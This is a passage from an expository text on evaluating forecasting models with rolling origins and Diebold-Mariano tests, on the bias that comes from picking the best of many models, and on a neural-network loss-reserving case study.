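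The gains were much smaller on real data. For each of the 100,000 series in the M4 competition, Staněk predicted how large the errors of two standard methods would be on the final part of the series. Compared with the plain average of test errors, the new weights reduced the mean squared error of that prediction by 13.0% for exponential smoothing and 10.6% for automatic ARIMA. Staněk estimates that the true reductions are about twice as large, because the error on the final part is a noisy measurement. The weights helped even though 90% of the series had a trend, but they helped less on seasonal series and hardly at all on daily series.

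The method picked the better of the two models for 56.1% of the series, barely more than the 55.8% for the plain average. It is therefore mainly useful for someone, such as a planner setting safety stocks, who has a short and fairly stable series and needs to know how large the error will be. It would probably do little for a forest or a large network that nearly memorizes its training data, since training errors close to zero can't show which periods were hard. It could also mislead when the series is changing. For model A, whose error rose from 4 to 25, it might attribute part of a real deterioration to chance.

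### What to publish beside the total

The analyst should choose the weights before seeing the scores, since anyone who can choose afterwards could make either A or B the winner. The test of the insurance network discussed later involves such a choice too. Along with the total, the analyst should state the weights, the number of forecasts in each split, and whether the root came before or after averaging. The most useful addition is the error for each split and horizon. This is the complete table for the persistence forecasts of the shop's sales, in squared units:

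| Origin | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead | 3 months ahead | Split MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 16 | 81 | 49 | 48.7 |
| July | 25 | 9 | 64 | 32.7 |
| August | 4 | 9 | 64 | 25.7 |
| September | 25 | 100 | 64 | 63.0 |
| MSE by horizon | 17.5 | 49.8 | 60.3 | 42.5 |

Readers can apply any weights to these figures. For example, someone who trusts only the latest conditions can use the September row. Each cell is a single squared error, so the differences between cells are mostly noise. With many series, each cell would be an average and the pattern would be more reliable.

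Even this table does not show how much the forecast for one date changes from origin to origin. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulated two forecasters with practically identical accuracy one, two and three periods ahead. One moved steadily towards the right answer as the date approached, while the other jumped from one side of it to the other. A seller who ordered stock early and then adjusted the order earned 0.8% to 3.5% more with the steady forecaster. Analysts who use overlapping test windows can therefore also report the average change between successive forecasts for the same date.

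## Comparing models and judging whether a difference is real

With size weights, model A in the previous section had a total error of 10.2 and model B 10.8. That gap of 0.6 could easily be chance. On the three splits, A's MSE minus B's was −6, −1 and +11. These differences have a standard deviation of 8.7, so their average has a standard error of about 5, much larger than the gap. This calculation treats the three splits as independent. With more origins placed closer together, that assumption usually fails, and the standard error comes out too small.

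### Why errors from successive origins move together

Suppose the 60-month series is a random walk and an analyst scores persistence six months ahead, moving the origin by three months each time. The error of the forecast from month 36 is the sum of the steps in months 37 to 42, and the error from month 39 is the sum of the steps in months 40 to 45. The two errors share three of their six steps, so their correlation is 0.5. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, notes that even the best possible forecasts several steps ahead have correlated errors.

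Successive origins also share most of their training data. With an expanding window, the models fitted at months 51 and 54 both use the first 51 months, so a coefficient estimated badly at one origin will be estimated almost as badly at the next. One-step-ahead errors are also correlated when a model has too few lags.

The table shows how much the overlap reduces the precision of the MSE estimate on the random walk. For each step size, it gives the number of independent squared errors that would estimate the MSE equally well. It uses the earlier 60-month layouts, with a first origin at month 36, and assumes the walk's steps are normally distributed.

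| Step (months) | Origins | Equivalent independent errors, 1 month ahead | Equivalent independent errors, 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Moving the origin every month instead of every six months adds 15 errors at the six-month horizon, but together they provide only about as much information as one independent error. At the one-month horizon, each extra origin adds as much information as an independent error.

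In *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) test whether Google searches help predict COVID-19 figures. They use 400-day windows that move one day at a time, an extreme case of overlap in which neighbouring windows share 399 days. They report the proportion of windows in which searches helped, and sensibly interpret it as a measure of how long the effect lasted, not as a count of independent confirmations.

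### The Diebold-Mariano test

The usual test allows for this correlation. Let dₖ be the loss of model A minus the loss of model B at origin k, with both models scored on the same dates. The loss can be the squared error, or the MSE over all horizons from that origin. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V / K), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_q)

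Here d̄ is the average of the K differences, γ₀ is their variance, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j origins apart. If all the covariances are zero, this is the ordinary t statistic for paired data. Positive covariances make V larger and the statistic smaller.

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, designed their test to work with many kinds of loss, including those that penalise forecasts more for being too low than for being too high. It also allows the two models' errors to be correlated and to have nonzero means. As Iacone (2024) points out, the test needs only the errors, not the models, so an analyst can use it to compare a neural network with a manager's guesses.

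Suppose there are 24 monthly origins, A does worse by 0.5 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. If the differences are independent, V is 4, the standard error is √(4/24) = 0.41, and t is 0.5 / 0.41 = 1.22. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5 and those further apart have none, γ₁ is 2 and V is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. The standard error rises to 0.58 and t falls to 0.87. The 24 correlated origins then provide as much information about the average difference as 12 independent ones.

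| Treatment of the correlation | V | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 4 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Count the lag-1 covariance at half weight | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Count the lag-1 covariance in full | 8 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Assume that it fades slowly (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, …) | 12 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With 24 origins, t has to exceed about 2.07 to be significant at the 5% level, so B's lead isn't significant under any of these treatments. This doesn't show that the models are equally good. With the standard error of 0.58, a 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.7 to 1.7, so B could be much better than A or somewhat worse.

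The analyst has to choose q, the number of covariances to include. For forecasts h periods ahead with the origin moving one period at a time, the usual choice is h − 1, because forecasts further apart share no steps. In small samples, the statistic still finds too many differences. A standard correction, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published in 1997, multiplies it by

√[(K + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/K) / K]

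and compares the result with the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With 24 origins and h = 2, the factor is 0.94, which reduces 0.87 to 0.81. For forecasts six months ahead it is 0.77.

The estimate of V can even be negative, which leaves no standard error to divide by. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently with forecasts several steps ahead and sample sizes common in practice. For example, if the estimated correlations are −0.4 at lag 1 and −0.2 at lag 2, the estimate of V is γ₀ × (1 − 0.8 − 0.4), or −0.2γ₀. Giving distant covariances less weight prevents this. With weights of 2/3 at lag 1 and 1/3 at lag 2, the estimate becomes 0.33γ₀. The drawback is that the same weighting understates a positive correlation, as the second row of the table shows.

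The test also assumes that the expected difference stays constant over time. The differences between A and B went from −6 to −1 to +11, so this assumption probably doesn't hold for them. The average difference would then be a poor guide to which model will be better next year, even with enough origins to make it significant.

The usual critical values don't apply when one fitted model is a special case of the other, for instance because the larger model only adds one input. If the extra input is useless, the two sets of forecasts become nearly identical as the training data grow, and both the average difference and its standard error shrink towards zero. Econometricians have separate tests for these nested models. Estimation error also matters, because a complicated model may be closer to the truth and still forecast worse if its coefficients are poorly estimated. Giacomini and White (2006),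 in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, keep this effect in the comparison instead of letting it vanish as the sample grows, and they allow both models to be wrong. Their approach uses a sliding window of fixed length and suits someone choosing between two forecasting procedures, each with its own window and fitting method.

### How many origins are enough

If B's true advantage in the 24-origin example is 0.5, we would need about 126 origins for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, assuming independent differences. With the lag-1 correlation of 0.5, we would need about 251, or 21 years of monthly origins.

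Ashley simulated pairs of models with equal true accuracy and measured how much their MSEs differed by chance. For normally distributed errors, the table gives the ratio of the worse MSE to the better one that would be exceeded by chance only 5% of the time. A 20% reduction in MSE corresponds to a ratio of 1.25.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Autocorrelation of each model's errors | 10 test periods | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
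|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.22 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

Ashley concludes that detecting a 20% reduction typically takes more than 100 test periods, and that a test with far fewer than 40 is unlikely to be adequate. The bottom rows are more encouraging, because models that miss on the same dates in the same direction are easier to compare. The shared part of their errors cancels. Two good models of one series often have highly correlated errors, so 80 origins may be enough.

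Results from real forecasts are consistent with the simulations. Ashley describes a model of US stock-price growth that two other researchers tested on 96 quarters. Its MSE was 16% below that of a no-change forecast, and the Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.06. Its MSE was 8% below that of a constant-growth forecast, with a p-value of 0.22.

A second example shows that a short test can mislead. Over 16 quarters, one model of US wheat consumption had an MSE 19% below another's, and a test that resamples the observed errors gave a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. Both models had large errors in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15% and the p-value was between 0.03 and 0.14.

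Benchmarks also differ in how many test windows they use. In *QUITOBENCH*, a benchmark of traffic on the payment platform Alipay, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark, for using too few. GIFT-Eval moves the origin by a full horizon each time, so its test windows never overlap, and it uses at most 20 per series. At long horizons a series may get only one or two windows, and its score then depends heavily on where they fall. QuitoBench moves the origin one step at a time, so a test period of T steps gives T − H + 1 windows for a horizon of H steps.

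The criticism is fair, but overlapping windows add less evidence than their number suggests. QuitoBench's hourly test period runs from 28 July to 19 August 2023, which is 552 hours. At its longest horizon, 512 hours, GIFT-Eval's method would fit one window into that period and QuitoBench's fits 41. All 41 windows share the same 472 hours, so they amount to little more than one test. (An appendix instead gives the test period as about 1,536 hours, which would allow 1,025 windows, or three without overlap.) For persistence on a random walk, scored at a single long horizon over a long test period, sliding one step at a time gives the equivalent of about one and a half times as many independent errors as using windows that don't overlap. Overlapping windows also remove the arbitrary choice of where the windows start, which is a good reason to use them when forecasting takes little compute. Getting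 much more independent evidence requires a longer test period. Half of GIFT-Eval's series have fewer than 200 points, so no layout could give them many long test windows.

### Many series on the same dates

Even with thousands of series, the loss differences can be correlated because the series cover the same period. The electricity benchmark in Erbil gives 1,824 loss differences for each pair of models (38 houses at 48 origins), but the cold week in December affected every house at once. A safer test averages the 38 differences at each origin and applies the Diebold-Mariano formula to the resulting 48 values. Forecasts of the next 30 days from weekly origins overlap with those from the four following origins, so the formula should include the autocovariances of these values for at least the first four lags.

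Treating every series as independent evidence can make almost any difference statistically significant. In QuitoBench, the neural network CrossFormer had an average absolute error of 0.279 and the pretrained model Chronos-2 had 0.314. With 232,200 scored results across ten models, the p-value for this pair was about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. But the average difference between them was only 0.067 of its standard deviation, and Xue and colleagues call them practically indistinguishable. Which models do better also depends on the mix of tasks. With 96 steps of history, the neural networks trained on the platform's data had lower errors than the pretrained models (0.343 against 0.455), but with 1,024 steps the pretrained models had lower errors (0.245 against 0.299).

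A comparison of forecasting models should report both the size of the difference in average error and a test of whether that difference is statistically significant. For example, TimesFM-3 had a higher error than AutoARIMA on recent economic series, but the difference was not significant.

### A reversal at one station

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) compares persistence, XGBoost and SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA, on forecasts of PM10 one to seven days ahead at a monitoring station in Elche, Spain. PM10 is airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. The paper defines skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's RMSE to that of persistence, so a skill of 0.25 means an RMSE 25% lower than that of persistence, and a negative skill means that persistence is better.

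On a single forward split, with training on 2017 to 2022 and testing on 2023, XGBoost's skill was between 0.23 and 0.30 at every horizon. Over 47 monthly origins from 2020 to 2023, with an expanding window, its average skill was −0.19 one day ahead, close to zero at two to four days, and between 0.07 and 0.14 at five to seven. At one day, it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. Over the same origins, SARIMA's skill was positive and higher than XGBoost's at every horizon, rising from 0.03 at one day to 0.20 at six.

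This is weaker evidence of a reversal than the title suggests, because García Crespi and colleagues report no single-split result for SARIMA. XGBoost beat persistence on the single split, but SARIMA might have beaten XGBoost there too. The two tests also cover different years. The rolling origins include 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and their earliest models were trained on only three years of data, with about half of the first year missing.

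The rolling-origin skill also appears to be an average of monthly skills, while the single split gives one skill for the whole year. As with R², averaging and pooling can give very different results. Suppose persistence has an RMSE of 10 in a dusty month and 2 in a calm one, and a model has 7 and 4. The monthly skills are 0.3 and −1.0, which average −0.35, but pooling the squared errors first gives a skill of 0.21. This difference cannot be the whole explanation in Elche, because XGBoost's median skill one day ahead was also negative.

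García Crespi and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their results as specific to one station. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva's particle-pollution study, repeated the one-day comparison on another compilation of the same station's records, with fewer missing days. XGBoost's skill was +0.13 instead of −0.19. With a stricter filter on incomplete data it fell to −0.15, but SARIMA still didn't do better. None of the three Diebold-Mariano tests between the models was significant, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.29. Monahan and da Silva also tried 30 refitting calendars. Among the changes they tested, the choice of calendar accounted for 88.5% of the variation in one-day skill.

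### The same question at 790 stations

Monahan and da Silva then checked how often the choice of test changes the winner at 425 European and 365 US stations, which they analysed separately. They scored the single forward split and the rolling origins on the same dates, which the Elche study did not do. They counted the winner as changed if the two tests picked different models for at least four of the seven horizons.

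Near-equal models may swap places after any small change, so comparing the rankings from two tests requires knowing how much the rankings shift when one test changes slightly. To measure this, the study also refitted every model after moving the end of the single split's training data by one or three months, and after moving the rolling origins' refitting dates by 15 days.

| Stations and models | Single split against rolling origins | Rolling origins, refitting dates moved | Single split, training end moved |
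|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, three models | 35.3% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| US, three models | 31.5% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Europe, nine models | 60.2% | 22.8% | 27.2% |
| US, nine models | 67.4% | 27.4% | 16.2% |

With three models, switching between the tests changed the winner at about a third of stations, many times more often than changing the convention did. Little of this is due to the static models' old training data. When Monahan and da Silva trained those models on data right up to the start of the test period in Europe, disagreement between the rankings fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, on their scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (fully reversed).

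With nine models, there are more close competitors, and moving the refitting dates by just two weeks changed the winner at more than a fifth of stations. When a study reports one winner from one run, an arbitrary choice of date may have determined which model won.

Scoring models on different dates can make their ranking look even less stable. In an earlier version of the nine-model check, shifting the refitting calendar also moved almost all the scored dates, and the winner changed at 85.9% of stations. When the scored dates were identical, the winner changed at 22.8%. Most of the apparent instability came from testing on different days, which is another reason to be cautious about the Elche comparison.

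The 35.3% has a wide margin of error. If the 425 stations were independent, its 95% interval would be about 31% to 40%. But neighbouring stations behave alike, so Monahan and da Silva resampled whole countries and got an interval of 22.1% to 47.6%.

A change of winner also doesn't mean that choosing the wrong model would make forecasts much less accurate. After a correction for the number of stations, Diebold-Mariano tests found a difference in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and rankings were less stable at the other 342. Monahan and da Silva also computed the model confidence set, a group of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability. Under rolling origins, this set contained all three models in 65.3% of cases. The single split's winner fell outside it for most horizons at only one station (0.24%). Monahan and da Silva consider checking whether the winner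 falls outside the set too weak a criterion to be useful, because the sets are so wide. The wide sets could also mean that the choice of model matters little at many stations. The results can't show which reading is right, because failing to find a difference between models doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

Monahan and da Silva call both tests legitimate, but the rolling-origin result is the relevant one for an agency that refits its models every month. The wide confidence sets weaken that result, though the disagreement between the tests does not.

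### Why the best of many models looks too good

When an analyst tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest test error, that error is partly luck and tends to be lower than the model's true error. Suppose ten models all have a true MSE of 10, and chance gives each measured MSE a standard error of 1. If the measurements are independent, the lowest of the ten will average about 8.5. With a hundred models it will average about 7.5. In both cases, the chosen model's MSE in use will still be 10.

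Testing models on the same dates reduces the bias from picking the lowest error, because their measured errors tend to rise and fall together. If ten equally accurate models have a true error of 10 and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.9, the lowest measured error still averages 9.5. That 5% improvement is due to chance, and it is about the size of many published gains. The bias grows with the number of models and shrinks as the test gets longer. When the models really do differ, choosing the one with the lowest error is still sensible, but that error tends to understate the model's future error.

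Running more significance tests raises the chance of a false positive. If ten models are no better than a baseline and each is tested against it at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to beat it is 40% when the tests are independent. Testing each at 0.5% brings that chance below 5%. Monahan and da Silva's European comparison contains 8,925 pairwise tests, so if no models differed, about 450 would be significant at the 5% level on average. They reduced these tests to one decision per station before correcting for multiple tests.

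Trying different evaluation settings also counts as making several attempts. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list exchange-rate studies that use training windows of 93, 120 or 216 months, usually without reporting any others. A researcher who tries several windows and reports the most favourable one will find predictive ability too often. Fixing one window in advance avoids this but may miss a real effect that only appears with another length. They propose computing the test for every window between 15% and 85% of the sample, then taking either the largest statistic or the average, with critical values that allow for the search.

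### The untouched final block

The simplest correction is to keep the last stretch of data out of every decision. For the 60-month series, the analyst could reserve months 49 to 60:

```
Choosing the model      origins 36, 39, 42     tests end by month 48
Final measurement       origins 48, 51, 54     tests cover months 49–60
```

The analyst compares all the candidates on the origins in the first row, picks one, and fixes its inputs, settings, window length and refitting schedule. The analyst then tests the chosen model and persistence once on the final origins. At each of these origins the model trains on all the data up to that date, so reserving the block doesn't make its training data older. In the example with ten equal models, the winner's error on the final block averages 10, because the luck that made it win on the earlier dates doesn't carry over. The error on the final block is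 the one to publish as the expected error. The analyst can then refit the model on all 60 months and put it into use.

The block corrects the bias only if nobody has looked at it. An analyst who dislikes the result, changes the model and scores the block again is now using the block to choose a model, and so is one who removes a model because of its score on the block.

This approach reduces precision, because the choice of model here rests on three origins instead of seven and the final error rests on a single year. As calculated earlier, the MSE for those twelve months has a standard error of at least 41%. An unusual last year can make a good model look bad, so the errors from the earlier origins are worth publishing too, labelled as the ones used to choose the model.

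When the series is too short for a separate block, the analyst can test the selection procedure itself. At each origin, the program picks the model with the lowest error on the test periods that have already ended, then scores that model's next forecast. At month 48 it would choose using origins 36, 39 and 42, and at month 54 it could also use 45 and 48. This way, no forecast influences the choice of the model that made it. The resulting error measures the rule "use whichever model has done best so far" rather than any single model, since the choice may change from one origin to the next.

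Data from other places can serve the same purpose. Monahan and da Silva refined some of their criteria while working on the first 425 stations, then fixed the procedure and ran it once on 791 stations they had set aside. The winner changed at 20.3% of the 271 background stations and 23.1% of the 520 traffic and industrial stations in this second group, compared with 35.3% in the original group. The margins of error overlap, and the 271 background stations lie in only four countries, so the drop may be due to location. The rate over all 1,216 stations is about 27%, which is probably a better guide to a new European station than the original 35.3%.

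### What to report

1. Give the first and last origin, the horizon, the step, the training window and the refitting dates.
2. Score every model, including persistence, on the same dates.
3. Report the average loss difference with an interval, and state how many covariances the standard error includes.
4. Give the number of test windows that don't overlap next to the total number of origins.
5. Move the refitting dates by a week or two, or the end of the training data by a month or so, and report how often the winner changes.
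6. Count every model, setting and window length tried, including the abandoned ones.
7. Report the error on the final block, and how many times anyone scored a model on it.

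## A complete example: projecting insurance claims with a neural network

Insurers often pay for an accident months or years after it happens, so they hold back money, called reserves, to cover those later payments. Al-Mudafer, Avanzi, Taylor and Wong (2021), in *Stochastic loss reserving with mixture density neural networks*, used rolling-origin evaluation to choose a neural network for estimating reserves. The project began as Al-Mudafer's honours thesis, *Probabilistic Forecasting with Neural Networks Applied to Loss Reserving* (2020), which explains how the splits work and where they failed.

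### The loss triangle

Actuaries arrange past payments by the quarter of the accident and the delay before payment. Here is a small invented example at the end of quarter 4, in thousands of dollars:

| Accident quarter | Paid in the same quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 | ? |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | ? | ? |
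| 4 | 100 | ? | ? | ? |

The known payments form a triangle, and those made in the same calendar quarter lie on a diagonal. The latest diagonal runs from 100 at the bottom left to 20 at the top right. Each question mark has known payments to its left, for the same accidents, and above it, for the same delay. But the question marks all fall in later calendar quarters than any known payment, so filling them in is a projection. If an analyst withheld a random cell from the triangle, the training set would usually contain later payments.

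The traditional method, the chain ladder, assumes that payments build up in the same proportions for every accident quarter. Accident quarters 1 to 3 cost 300 in total in their first quarter and 480 by the end of the second, which gives a factor of 1.6. The next two factors are 1.25 and 1.1. Accident quarter 4 has cost 100 so far, so its forecast total is 100 × 1.6 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 220, of which 120 is still to be paid. Adding 60 for accident quarter 3 and 20 for accident quarter 2 gives a reserve of 200.

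The study's classical benchmark, the cross-classified over-dispersed Poisson model, gives the same central estimates as the chain ladder and assigns each payment a variance proportional to its expected size. Regulators need more than a central estimate. Australian rules, for example, require reserves that have at least a 75% probability of being sufficient.

### Balona and Richman's earlier use of rolling origins

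Most earlier studies of neural networks on triangles had no test set inside the triangle, according to Al-Mudafer's review. One used a random tenth of the cells for validation, and two others used the latest calendar years. Balona and Richman (2020), in *The Actuary and IBNR Techniques*, had already applied rolling origins to triangles, but only to choose among traditional methods. (IBNR stands for "incurred but not reported", meaning claims that insurers haven't heard about yet.)

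One of their cases was a Swiss insurer's liability claims for accidents from 1979 to 1997, with payments known up to 2015. They compared 40 versions of the chain ladder, which differed in how many recent accident years they used and in whether they dropped the highest or lowest growth factors. They refitted each version as each new diagonal arrived, scored it over 13 calendar years, and averaged the scores. One score measured the error in the next year's payments, and the other measured how much the estimated final cost changed from one year to the next.

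The version with the lowest next-year error predicted the final costs slightly worse than the basic chain ladder, with an RMSE of 675 compared with 670, and ranked 27th of the 40. The version with the steadiest estimates had an RMSE of 618 and ranked 12th. Testing one year ahead was a poor guide to costs that can take decades to emerge. This is only one triangle, but it shows the same mismatch between test horizon and forecast horizon as the earlier examples.

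### The network and its two splits

Al-Mudafer and colleagues' network takes only two inputs, the accident quarter and the delay. For each cell, it outputs a mixture of up to four normal distributions. A mixture with 80% weight on a distribution centred on 100 and 20% on one centred on 150 has a central estimate of 110. A mixture can have a long upper tail, and its variance doesn't have to follow its mean as it does in the classical model.

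Their triangle has 40 accident quarters and 40 delays, so 820 cells are known and 780 are in the future. Because the aim is extrapolation, Al-Mudafer split the triangle by calendar quarter, twice:

| Split | Mainly training | Mainly validation | Test | Test cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarters 1–26 | Quarters 27–30 | Quarters 31–40 | 355 |
| 2 | Quarters 1–32 | Quarters 33–36 | Quarters 37–40 | 154 |

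This is a rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window and origins at quarters 30 and 36. The first split tests projections up to ten quarters ahead but leaves less data for training. The second uses almost the whole triangle to check how well the network captures the trends in the data.

The word "mainly" is in the table because the triangle has little data at its corners. The newest accident quarters have payments only at short delays, and the longest delays have payments only from the oldest accidents. Al-Mudafer therefore kept the first three accident quarters and the first three delays in training instead of the validation blocks. The stopping rule then gave little weight to the second and third delays, so some cells at these delays from earlier accident quarters were used for validation instead.

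Even the first split is easier than the real task in one respect. The 780 future cells fall in calendar quarters 41 to 79, and only 345 of them (44%) lie within ten quarters of the last known diagonal. The difference matters less for claims that insurers settle quickly, because most of the money falls in the first few quarters.

### One score for each choice of settings

The loss for a cell is −ln f(X), where X is the actual payment and f is the probability density that the network predicted for it. Suppose two forecasts are normal distributions centred on 100, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 20. If the payment is 100, the losses are 3.2 and 3.9, so the narrow forecast is better. If the payment is 120, the losses are 5.2 and 4.4, so the wide one is better. The loss therefore penalises both inaccurate and overconfident forecasts.

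The study trained each candidate several times on each split, with different starting weights, and combined the results in three steps:

E₁ = average loss over the n₁ cells of the first test set, averaged over the training runs

E₂ = average loss over the n₂ cells of the second test set, averaged over the training runs

E = (n₁E₁ + n₂E₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

This is the size-weighted average from the section on combining split errors. Calendar quarter t has t known cells, so if every cell counts, n₁ = 31 + 32 + … + 40 = 355 and n₂ = 37 + 38 + 39 + 40 = 154. The weights are 355/509 = 0.70 and 154/509 = 0.30. (The thesis prints the first two steps as sums over cells, not averages. Taken literally, that would count the size of each test set twice and raise the first split's weight to 0.84, but averages are probably what it means.)

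These weights favour the first split, but the newest cells still count heavily because quarters 37 to 40 are in both test sets. Their 154 cells account for 308 of the 509 scored forecasts, or 61%.

Some of the scored cells have no equivalent in actual reserving, where every accident quarter and every delay has at least one known payment. In the first split, 55 test cells belong to accident quarters that had not begun at the origin, and another 55 to delays that no accident quarter had reached. The classical model has no coefficients for such cells, but the network can forecast them because it treats the quarter and the delay as numbers. Without these cells and the 20 like them in the second split, the weights would be 0.65 and 0.35.

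Al-Mudafer searched the settings one stage at a time. The earlier stages tested five strengths of the penalty on large weights, six strengths of the penalty on large predicted spreads, and three rates of dropout, which switches off network nodes at random during training. The last stage tested 24 random combinations of the numbers of neurons, layers and distributions. Each search therefore had 38 candidates, and Al-Mudafer chose the one with the lowest E.

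The study's "test" sets therefore serve to choose settings, so this report would call them validation data. The chosen network's E probably underestimates its future loss. The published accuracy figures don't depend on E, because they come from the 780 future cells. The researchers could score those cells because a simulator had generated the whole square of payments. An insurer with a real triangle couldn't do this, and would need to keep some diagonals out of the search to measure the chosen network's error.

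### Stopping and the final fit

Early stopping used a patience of 1,000 epochs, far longer than the 2 to 20 epochs in the examples from the section on early stopping. The validation error commonly rose for hundreds of epochs before it fell again, so a short patience would often have kept a poorly trained network. Training usually ran for more than 5,000 epochs, which was practical because an epoch over at most 820 cells takes very little computation.

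After the search, the researchers trained five networks with the winning settings and different starting weights. They used no test set this time, and again used the latest calendar quarters mainly for validation. The final forecast for each cell is the average of the five predicted distributions. If each network uses two normal distributions, the average is a mixture of ten.

The thesis does not describe refitting the networks on all the data after training stopped. If the last validation block was four quarters long, like the earlier ones, the networks' weights depended mostly on payments up to quarter 36, while the first forecast was for quarter 41.

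### Results against the classical model

The thesis tested the method on 40 simulated triangles, ten in each of four settings. The 2021 paper reports five. The table gives the network's RMSE as a percentage of the classical model's, so a figure below 100% means the network had the lower error.

| Setting | Individual cells, thesis | Individual cells, 2021 paper | Total reserves, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
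| Simple claims, settled quickly | 92.4% | 92.2% | 117.8% |
| Claims settled faster over time | 21.0% | 30.8% | 5.7% |
| Inflation shock at quarter 30 | 75.9% | 85.4% | 44.7% |
| Highly volatile claims | 67.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| Fifth setting | not included | 84.2% | not included |

The network predicted individual cells better than the classical model in every setting. The gain was largest where insurers settled claims faster over time. The classical model assumes that every accident quarter has the same pattern of delays, so it overestimated the later payments there.

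In the simple setting, the classical model predicted total reserves better, even though its errors on individual cells were larger. Cell errors partly cancel in the total if they differ in sign. If the errors in the 780 cells were independent, the RMSE of the total would be about √780, or 28, times that of a cell. In the thesis it was 76 times for the network and 60 times for the classical model, so the network's errors more often had the same sign. One likely reason is that the network slightly overestimated payments at long delays, where there was little data.

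In the volatile setting, the network's score for the 99.5% quantile of total reserves was also nearly twice as bad as the classical model's. That quantile determines how much capital an insurer must hold under European rules.

The benchmark was also fairly weak. Al-Mudafer acknowledges that the network's results are only as good as the benchmark it beat. Three of the thesis's four settings depart from the classical model's assumption of one stable pattern, and an experienced actuary would normally adjust for such changes. Al-Mudafer did make adjustments of this kind to the network. In one setting, Al-Mudafer added a penalty that kept forecasts for delays 35 to 39 between 0 and 5,000, and illustrated the improvement with plots that include the simulated future. An insurer would have to choose such limits without seeing that future.

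### The failure after an inflation shock

In the third setting, payments grew by an extra 8% a year from calendar quarter 30 onward, including in the future cells. The network failed to capture this growth with either of the two standard splits. In the first split, almost all the data after the change were in the test set, so the network could not have learned the extra growth with any settings. In the second split, only 93 of the 528 cells in quarters 1 to 32 came from quarter 30 or later. The final fit again withheld the newest quarters.

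The problem was visible in the residuals, as the small triangle shows. Suppose inflation of 10% a quarter begins in quarter 4, so that the latest diagonal becomes 110, 66, 44 and 22. Inflation acts along diagonals, but the chain ladder works only with rows and columns, so it now forecasts future payments of 229, whereas they will total 254 if inflation continues. Working backwards from each row's latest total with the same factors gives fitted values for the known cells. The residuals add up to zero in every row, but they add up to −5.9 over the payments of quarter 3 and +4.1 over those of quarter 4. A run of positive residuals on the latest diagonals is a sign that a model has missed a recent change, and an actuary can check for it using only known payments.

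To repair the network, Al-Mudafer replaced the two splits for this setting:

1. Divide the triangle into quarters 1 to 29 and quarters 30 to 40.
2. Draw a test set of 10% of all the cells at random from the later part.
3. Draw a validation set of another 10%, half from the later part and half from the whole triangle.
4. Train on the rest.
5. Return these cells to training and draw new validation and test cells for the second split.

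The final fit used validation cells drawn in the same way. Each training set now included about 250 of the 385 cells from quarter 30 onwards, and the forecasts captured the shock much more accurately.

This repair meant dropping the rolling origins. A random test cell from quarter 35 has training cells from quarters 34 and 36, so the new test measures interpolation within the inflation period. The repair worked because the extra inflation stayed at 8% in the future cells. If inflation had fallen back in quarter 41, the test could not have detected the change. In Cai and Ye's results, described earlier, validating on random data also worked better on average than validating on the latest periods. It might have been possible to choose settings with rolling origins and then refit on the whole triangle for the number of epochs found, but the thesis doesn't report any attempt to do this.

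The thesis credits the rolling origins with producing smooth and accurate projections. However, it does not train the same networks with an ordinary random split and compare their forecasts of the future cells. The gains over the classical model could therefore come from the flexible network, the averaging of five fits, the search over settings or the splits. The thesis directly compares splitting methods only after the inflation shock, where the partly random split did better.

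### Later work on reserving

Some of the same researchers switched to a single split when they combined 18 traditional and statistical models on triangles of the same size (Avanzi, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving*). They used the latest calendar quarters to set each model's weight, because a random split "can not adequately validate the extrapolating capability" of such models. They regard the rolling-origin method as designed mainly for choosing between models, not for combining them. After setting the weights, they refitted every model on the whole triangle, so the final forecasts used the newest diagonals.

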